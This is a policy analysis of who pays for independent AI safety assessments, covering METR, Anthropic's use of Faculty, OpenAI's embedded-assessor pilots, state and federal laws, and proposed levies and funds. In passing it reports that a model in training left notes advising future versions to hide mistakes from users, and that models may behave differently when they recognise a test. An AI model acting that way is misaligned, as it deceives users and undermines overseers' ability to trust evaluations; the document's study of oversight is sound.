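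METR could probably have afforded the $400,000 of tokens. CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so $400,000 is 3% of the first sum and less than 1% of the second. But buying the tokens would have meant paying OpenAI, so METR would have needed a different tool to be independent. With $400,000 in cash, the investigators could have used a rival's model, although OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its internal records to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided both problems, if it was good enough for the work.

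The credits let METR closely examine a rare and serious failure, and gave OpenAI an outside diagnosis and a report with METR's name on it. They probably cost OpenAI much less than their list price. If its usual terms applied, OpenAI also reviewed the report before METR published it. The extra four days, which only OpenAI could grant, may have mattered as much as the credits.

### Anthropic's payment to Faculty

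Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It then announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic chose Faculty and pays Accenture directly, citing the "importance and urgency" of the work. In a statement quoted by CNBC, it added that "long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources".

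This arrangement did badly in the Gujarat experiment, as Anthropic seems to recognise. One advantage over the others is that the company whose models are being tested bears the cost, without subsidy from taxpayers, donors or rivals. Paying cash also allows a developer to hire a large firm quickly, at a time when METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

CNBC did not report the fee, and the fee may not be Accenture's main financial interest. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 employees to use Claude and to sell services based on it. An unfavourable report on Claude could hurt those sales, though the damage would be limited because Accenture also sells services based on competitors' models. A pooled fund that paid Faculty's fee would not remove this interest, so the fund's administrator would need to look at the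 assessor's whole group of companies.

Anthropic also conceded that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In October it was still unclear how much of Faculty's work the public would see.

### METR's own money at Anthropic

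Anthropic was also in discussions with METR and other non-profit evaluators, which planned to use their own funds to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation. If METR sent three people for six months, it would spend $750,000, about 1% of the commitments it had just raised, assuming for illustration that each person cost $500,000 a year including overheads.

Skilled people would run out sooner than money. Three people are more than 6% of METR's staff, so providing the same service to five developers would occupy nearly a third of the staff. A pooled fund would help only as fast as METR could hire.

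METR's donors would be paying for work similar to what Anthropic buys from Accenture, so they might be subsidizing Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with Faculty shows that it would pay for such work if it had to. The donors get something in return if METR publishes what it learns, because the public cannot easily get an account of Anthropic's safeguards from other experts whom Anthropic does not pay. If METR mainly reported faults privately for Anthropic to fix, the donors would be paying for part of Anthropic's engineering. The balance between public reports and private advice therefore matters more than the cost of the work.

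Even if METR paid its own costs, it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because it would need Anthropic's permission to enter the building.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, which it presented as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies.

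| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
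| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal workings | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, was the most open about payment. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept money from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover the cost of computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. METR usually refuses fees for work of this kind. Press reports of the agreements in ITPro and in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) do not mention whether OpenAI is paying Apollo or Goodfire. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI would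 have offered to pay them.

ITPro's figures for token use allow a rough estimate of the computing's value. Transluce's pilot covers about 30 working days, so an assessor would need about $18,000 worth of tokens at the rate of an ordinary OpenAI researcher, or $210,000 worth at the rate of the heaviest users among them. Apollo announced a team of six for four months, or about 510 working days in all, which would require about $300,000 worth of tokens at the ordinary rate and $3.6 million worth at the heavy one. Large experiments would add to this. These estimates use list prices for models on sale, but the assessors will also use unreleased models, which have no price and which nobody else could supply.

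The free computing lets the assessors do work they could not otherwise do. In Goodfire's case it helps OpenAI at least as much, because Goodfire will monitor training runs and help correct faults in them. Mowshowitz's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares this to contract work and welcomes it on those terms. It also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might sell itself to the developer it assesses has a financial interest far larger than any assessment fee, even if it has already refused once.

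Apollo also has commercial interests. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, and it offers a monitoring product, Watcher. Developers of AI agents are likely customers.

### What the four assessors may publish

The new agreements give assessors more freedom to describe their working conditions than the contract excerpts of 2025 did. Transluce controls the text of its report and will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or refused. It will send the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI cannot hide a finding from its own overseers by requesting redactions. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the pilot.

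OpenAI still has considerable control over the evidence. It can ask Transluce and Apollo to remove confidential information, though it agreed not to ask this of Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that it declined. Readers might then learn that an assessor had reached a worrying conclusion but not see enough evidence to judge it.

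OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix faults before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is standard practice among security researchers and prevents attackers from using a fault before it is fixed. It also means that the developer receives the bug report privately, and if the assessor doesn't charge for the report, the assessor's donors have paid for it.

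Apollo used its right to complain within three weeks. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. Apollo's research chief, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was limiting the work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had described the pilot as including access to models, training records and monitoring information. This is a single short news report, and the two accounts may refer to different stages of the work, but it suggests that the agreement left OpenAI to decide a good deal later.

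### The case for embedded work whoever pays

Assessors who work inside a company, even if it pays them, can find things that outsiders cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the traditional test of a finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch harm the model does while the company is using it internally. Such a test also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes records of their ordinary behaviour more valuable. Apollo concludes that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

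OpenAI's own findings support the point about training records. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who could only send questions to the finished model might never have seen the notes. Similarly, in the experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho, a little internal access helped more than many extra queries.

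Outside review can also be useful without the public knowing about it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it tried to estimate how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the resources to repeat the experiments, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods instead. It changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Those changes were useful whether or not OpenAI paid the reviewers.

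Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does embedded work, but the reasoning is sound when the purpose is to find and repair faults. It is weaker when the purpose is to reassure the public. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know that the assessor would have reported bad news, and it can't learn that from a repair nobody outside can verify. It would be sensible for developers to pay for work done mainly for their own engineers, such as Goodfire's, and for nobody to count that work as independent oversight.

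### Control of access and control of money

Critics of the November agreements mostly ignored the fees. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff those teams can speak to, and that the four assessors have very different amounts of time and access. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

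An assessor's chance of learning about a fault depends partly on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose a developer has 100 relevant employees and five of them know about a serious fault. An assessor who picks ten at random has a 42% chance of interviewing at least one of the five, and one who picks thirty has an 84% chance. If the developer picks the ten and leaves out those five, the chance is zero, however honest the assessor is and whoever pays for the assessment. This can happen without any intent to hide the fault, because managers may suggest the people they know best.

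Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and paying for an assessment does not make employees candid if they fear for their jobs.

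OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Some of its restrictions are reasonable. A developer has to check the background of anyone who handles its model weights, and Transluce's terms limit that screening to security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But OpenAI makes each of these decisions itself, and Transluce can appeal no further than a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

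Transluce's agreement is the clearest evidence that refusing payment is not enough to make an assessor independent. Transluce receives no fee, but OpenAI still approves its staff, rules on its requests for access and can ask for redactions. The five engagements do not show that money matters less than access, however, because the developer had more control over access than the assessor in every one. Comparing the two would require a case in which the developer paid the assessor but had no say over what it saw.

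Money also affects whether an assessor can refuse a developer's terms. METR can refuse fees because donors support it, but an evaluator with a smaller reserve might have to accept the terms or close. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need independence "financially and otherwise", and asked whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. A pooled fund that chose the assessor and paid the fee would help make Faculty more independent. It would change very little for Transluce, whose fee is already zero. Transluce would gain more from a rule that let somebody other than OpenAI decide its requests for access.

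## Funding designs in laws and proposals compared

American legislators have mostly let AI companies hire and pay their own assessors, the arrangement that did badly in Gujarat. The EU has given a public authority the power to examine models itself. Several researchers and campaign groups have proposed funds that would choose the assessors and pay them with the companies' money, but nobody has set one up yet.

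### What the laws and bills provide

| Measure | Who pays the assessor | Who picks the assessor | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The assessed company, at market rates | The company | No developer has to hire one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Exempt up to $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Connecticut's pilot | Presumably the company that volunteers | Presumably the company, from up to five that the state approves | Voluntary |
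| FRONTIER AI Act (US bill) | Unclear | Unclear, but the assessor needs a federal licence | Covers only "very large" developers |
| White House Accord | Usually the company | The company | Voluntary, and only large companies have signed |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | Apparently the EU budget | The Commission | No exemption for small companies |

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a system for designating IVOs by 2028. An IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", but it may not agree to payment that depends on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure to give a favorable result, but a company can still switch to another IVO the next year. Each IVO must also report yearly on changes to its funding that affect its independence,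 which should make dependence on a single client easier to see.

Developers also have less reason to hire an IVO than they did under earlier versions of the bill. Those versions, kept in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given a developer with a certified model a presumption of reasonable care if somebody sued it over an injury. Under the enacted version, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Certification is therefore worth less to developers, and they will pay less for it. The legislature also dropped a fee on IVOs that would have covered the state's costs, so taxpayers will probably bear them.

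Under the companion law, AB 1405, anyone who carries out a covered audit from January 2029 must register with the state and pay a yearly fee into a dedicated fund, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version, gives the agency's estimate that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If twenty auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a specialist with fewer than twenty staff would struggle. The legislature may use general taxation to keep the fee down. Many specialists may also avoid the fee, because SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a test of whether a model can deceive people usually falls outside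 that definition.

Illinois is the only state that requires developers to buy an audit. From 2028, a "large frontier developer" must hire an independent third party every year to examine its compliance with the Act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). FMG's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes these developers as companies that train models with exceptionally large amounts of computing and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the fee may not depend on the result and that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer. If the ban on other financial interests extends to an auditor's parent company, Anthropic could probably not use Faculty for its Illinois audit, since Faculty's owner, Accenture,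 sells services based on Claude.

The $500 million revenue threshold protects small companies, but a company that crosses it faces the whole cost at once. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost a developer just above the threshold 0.4% of its revenue, and a developer with $70 billion in revenue about 0.003%. Because the audit examines a company's procedures, a shared testing facility would earn money from it only if auditors bought tests there.

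Illinois and New York also charge large developers for the state's own costs. *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the Illinois fees, which *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Rewind 93.5) describes as proportional. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), New York charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the new oversight office is part of the state's financial regulator.

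These charges are levies, though they fund regulators rather than tests. Their effect on each developer depends on the formula used to divide the cost. Suppose three developers with revenues of $70 billion, $65 billion and $1 billion have to fund an office that costs $9 million a year. Equal shares would be $3 million each, or 0.3% of the smallest developer's revenue. If shares were proportional to revenue, the smallest developer would pay about $66,000.

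Connecticut's pilot lets the state approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. Kalkar and colleagues mention no public money for the assessments, so the companies that volunteer presumably pay. If they can choose among the approved IVOs, they have some room to look for a lenient one, though less than in California. An Ohio bill would license IVOs that are independent of the AI industry, but it would change little unless that independence rules out fees from the companies being assessed.

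The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments every six months and have the Department of Commerce license the IVOs. *The Frontier Act* (2026), the text published by Rep. Trahan's office, defines AI development spending to include training, security and evaluation. If the bill uses that spending to decide which developers are "very large", it would cover a young company with little revenue and a huge training budget, which the Illinois test would miss. Kalkar and colleagues do not report who would choose or pay the IVOs, and those two rules will largely determine whether the bill improves on the Illinois design.

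A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. In the model of leniency from the chapter on experiments, this would reduce L, the assessor's loss if somebody exposes a lenient report, so leniency would be in the assessor's interest more often.

The White House Accord is weaker than any of the laws. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). A company that appoints an external auditor normally pays it, but the Accord evidently allows other arrangements, since OpenAI counted its agreement with Transluce, which takes no fee, towards its commitments. Kalkar and colleagues warn that self-regulation of this kind "risks cheapening IVOs".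 Their concern is reasonable, because a developer that can meet its commitments with an auditor it chooses has less reason to accept a stricter one.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The Next Web reports that a scientific panel of 60 experts, established in June, can trigger the Commission's investigative powers by issuing an alert about a model. The AI Act sets no fee for these evaluations, so the cost appears to fall on the EU budget. Small companies are not exempt from the strictest duties, because these depend on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

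Developers in the EU still pay for part of the testing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has them give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies that sign the Code also commit to independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Under the Code, the developer finds the assessor, and the Commission can then check the result with experts the developer did not choose. This resembles the surprise rechecks in Gujarat, as long as the Commission uses its power often enough for developers to expect it.

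### Proposals that move the choice of assessor

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. In July 2025, they put the companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so a company would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the fees that large listed companies pay for financial audits. The fund would set the criteria for assessors, and choose and pay one for each job. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

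Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing. The data centre owners would pay the contribution on those machines and could recover it by raising prices for all their customers, including small developers that rent the same processors. This would create a hidden subsidy to the two companies whose models most need testing. Basing the charge on each developer's spending on computing, whether rented or bought, would avoid this.

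Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund. One public body would decide which assessors qualify as IVOs. A separately governed administrator inside that body would collect the companies' money in advance and spend it from five accounts:

1. Core verification pays for the assessments themselves, including monitoring.
2. A protected reserve pays for replication, retesting and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original assessor can veto its use.
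3. Grants for shared methods and new entrants pay for training, reusable tests and better access arrangements.
4. Public reporting pays for published summaries of findings across companies.
5. Administration pays for the registry, security, financial audits and appeals.

When a model needs an assessment, qualified IVOs submit detailed plans as bids. An independent committee rejects technically inadequate plans before comparing prices, so the cheapest assessor does not automatically win. The company can object to the choice if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of competence. The administrator pays the IVO as each stage of the work is completed, but never sees the findings and so cannot reward favourable ones. Fees would rise with the complexity of the assessment, and businesses that use AI would contribute once IVOs begin to assess their systems too.

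The design follows the Gujarat evidence closely, since the company loses control of the fee and the choice of assessor, and the reserve can pay for rechecks. Its weakness is that one public body designates the assessors, reviews their work and houses the fund that employs them. An IVO that offended the government could lose its licence and its income together. Kalkar and colleagues model oversight of the fund on the PCAOB, whose budget the SEC approves, but political control of the PCAOB has tightened in the past year. They also do not say how much each account should receive, so a cost-cutting administrator could leave the reserve almost empty.

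The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies would finance it through an opt-in fee. Garcia and Siegel Singh think private auditors should do the testing partly because two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. That is a good reason not to have civil servants write the findings, but the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so political pressure could still influence its choice of auditors.

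The opt-in fee is a greater problem. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, as the dirtiest plants in Gujarat seem to have done by submitting no audit. The remaining members must then cover the fixed costs, and some of them may leave too, as M did after S left in the testing facility example. The fee could work if membership brought something companies needed, such as eligibility for government contracts, but they would then have little choice about joining.

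Brundage and colleagues list insurers among the alternative payers. The Decoder reports that AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, expects insurers and business customers to push developers towards outside audits if governments do not require them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to developers that undergo credible assessments, but note that this is difficult when one failure could cause harm worldwide.

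An insurer that caps its coverage gains little from preventing damage above the cap. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $100 million, and there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. It would refuse to spend $2 million on an audit that prevented the accident, although the audit would be worth fifty times that much to the public. The gap would narrow if courts could hold developers liable for more of the damage and developers had to insure against it, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want stronger liability laws. Insurers are more likely to pay for tests of ordinary faults, such as a customer-service agent that issues wrong refunds.

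Business customers could also pay, but each would prefer to wait for another customer to commission the report.

Full public funding needs no new institution, since the UK institute already works this way. Small developers pay nothing, but without a power like the Commission's to require access, the institute still depends on developers to grant it.

### A levy of 0.1% of revenue

Brundage and colleagues observe that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), Axios put OpenAI's revenue at almost $70 billion a year. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and their figures are about two months apart. A levy of 0.1% would raise:

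0.001 × ($70 billion + $65 billion) = $135 million a year

The levy would raise about ten times the $13.6 million that METR received in contributions in 2024, and more than thirteen times the reported budget of the US government's testing centre. AVERI has raised $7.5 million. The UK institute's £66 million a year is about $86 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, so the levy could replace that funding and leave nearly $50 million over. If a developer passed on the whole levy, a $20 subscription would cost two cents more.

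The levy might raise money faster than anyone could spend it well. At an assumed $500,000 a year per person, $135 million would employ 270 people, in a field that has only a few hundred full-time staff. A legislature could avoid this by setting the budget first, as it does for the FDA and the PCAOB, and calculating the rate by dividing the budget by the payers' total revenue. Replacing METR's 2024 contributions would require a rate of about 0.01%. Some of the early money could go into Kalkar and colleagues' account for training and new entrants, because a fund cannot assign assessors at random until there are enough of them.

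Run rates also overstate what a levy would collect. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but a tax authority would use a company's accounts for a past year. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $2 billion to $6 billion over a year, the final run rate would be $72 billion, while the year's actual revenue would be about $48 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was only a little over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). A 0.1% levy on that would have raised about $20 million.

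Exempting small developers would reduce the fund by just $1 million if the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the Illinois threshold. OpenAI would owe $69.5 million and Anthropic $64.5 million. A company with $600 million in revenue would owe $100,000. Because the levy would apply only to revenue above the threshold, a company that crossed it would not face a sudden bill, as it would with a compulsory audit.

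Large companies that sell many products are much harder to charge fairly. Alphabet, Google's parent, has revenue of more than $400 billion a year, mostly from advertising. A levy on all of it would raise over $400 million, three times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic would pay together. A levy on its AI revenue alone would require deciding how much of a search advertisement's price is due to the AI answer above it, and Alphabet would have an incentive to argue for a small share. Training compute would be easier to measure, but charging for it would penalise inefficient training runs and miss some of the risk from heavy use of an existing model.

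### Which country pays

OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the US could collect the whole levy while Britain did much of the testing. Britain already pays for tests whose results protect people elsewhere. Britain, the US, France, Japan, five other countries and the European Commission cooperate on evaluation through a network. Brundage and colleagues describe a joint exercise, announced in July 2025, in which nine of the ten members tested AI agents, but they mention no rule for dividing the cost. If each government pays its own staff, as seems likely, the arrangement is fair enough when all of them do similar amounts of work, but much less fair when one institute has most of the capacity.

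CERN, the European physics laboratory, charges member states roughly in proportion to national income. If the US, the EU, Japan and Britain shared the UK institute's £66 million in this way, with economies in the ratio 30 : 20 : 4 : 4, Britain would pay about £4.6 million and the US about £34 million. The US would object that it could spend that money on its own centre, control the work, and keep its intelligence agencies' contributions secret. Britain would also lose some benefits of running its own institute, including early access to unreleased models and experts who can advise ministers at short notice.

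A government that does not contribute will still benefit from a published warning about a dangerous model. The institute that issues it could reserve detailed briefings for contributors, but it would be foolish to withhold a warning to save money, since an attacker in one country can hit targets in another. This makes national funding of common research hard to replace. Governments can more easily charge each other for specific help. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, member states may have to pay for advice from the scientific panel's experts.

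Another approach is for a country to charge developers a share of their revenue from customers there. If, for illustration, 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue came from Britain, a British levy of 0.1% on that revenue would raise $13.5 million, about a sixth of the institute's budget. Covering the whole budget would take a levy of about 0.64%, which is still small. But if every country with an institute did the same, developers would pay several times for similar tests.

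Governments could cut this duplication by recognising each other's reports. SB 813 directs the California agency to accept equivalent reports where practicable, and LegiScan's summary of the Illinois law mentions interoperability with certain other regimes. A government that accepted another's report would, however, rely on an assessor that it neither chose nor paid. Recognition would be safest if every government accepted reports only from assessors that a fund or regulator had assigned. Otherwise a developer could have its model assessed in the country with the most lenient assessors and use the report everywhere.

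### The designs compared

The ratings below assume that each scheme works as its designers intend. Only public funding and direct payment of assessors by developers have a record in AI testing, and those few years are too short to confirm the ratings.

| Design | Risk of hidden subsidy | Assessor's independence | Burden on small developers | Stability of income | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
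| Developer hires the assessor (Illinois, California) | Low | Weak | High without a threshold | Fair if compulsory, poor if voluntary | Low |
| Voluntary industry fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Medium | Fair | Low | Poor | Medium |
| Compulsory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Low to medium | Strong against companies, fair against government | Low | Good | Medium |
| Opt-in clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Low to medium | Fair | Low | Poor | Low |
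| Full public funding (UK institute) | High | Strong on money, weaker on access | None | Fair | High in the EU, lower elsewhere |
| Insurer pays | Low | Fairly strong, for insured risks | Medium | Poor for now | Low |

**Hidden subsidy.** Public funding does worst because the state gives developers tests they might otherwise have had to buy. A developer that hires its own assessor usually bears the full cost, although it can still gain from methods donors paid for. The voluntary fund rates worse than the compulsory one because of its capital-spending formula and because companies outside it could use its published work without paying. The compulsory fund could also create a cross-subsidy if its fees failed the incremental test, for instance by charging a small company with a very demanding model much less than the testing costs. The clearinghouse would probably need tax money to start, since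 companies cannot opt in until it exists. Premiums could subsidise careless developers within an insurer's pool, but competing insurers have a reason to charge them more.

**Independence.** The bans on result-based pay in California and Illinois are useful, but the company still decides whom to hire next year, so this design rates weak on independence. Both kinds of fund take that choice away from the company, but contributors to a voluntary fund can threaten to leave, as can members of the clearinghouse. Public testers do not need a developer's money, but the UK institute needs developers' cooperation, and ministers can change the institute's priorities. An insurer wants an accurate report on the risks it covers but has little interest in others, and it may accept a lenient assessor to win a large client.

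**Small developers.** A fixed audit fee is hardest on small companies, so the threshold in Illinois matters a lot. Sliding fees or a revenue allowance can make either fund nearly free for them. A small company can stay out of the clearinghouse, but it might lose customers if they came to expect its approval. The clearinghouse's rating could therefore worsen if it succeeds. An insurer would probably recover the cost of an audit from the premium, and a small company's premium has less room to absorb it.

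**Stability.** A compulsory fund has a legal claim on its income, but that income would depend on very few payers. OpenAI alone would provide just over half of the $135 million, so the fund would need a larger reserve than the FDA's. The voluntary designs could lose the same share whenever one company left, and would have no legal means of recovering it. A mandate like the one in Illinois would keep overall demand for audits steady, but any one assessor could lose a client every year. Public budgets usually last several years, as in Britain, but a new government can then cut them. The market for insuring developers against large AI accidents is too young to provide reliable income.

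**Legal exposure.** A company that buys its own audit raises few questions under subsidy or competition law. A fund run by rivals has to comply with competition law, which is a particular concern if members discuss release dates or exclude newcomers. A compulsory fund needs legislation in the US, because an agency cannot impose a general levy on its own. In the EU, the fund's money could count as state resources if a public body controls it. Congress would have to create the clearinghouse, but an optional fee for a service is easier to defend than a levy. Free public tests carry the most legal risk in the EU, where a competitor could argue that the state has relieved a developer of a normal business cost. British law gives them more room through its national-security exemption, and US law leaves fee decisions largely to the agencies.
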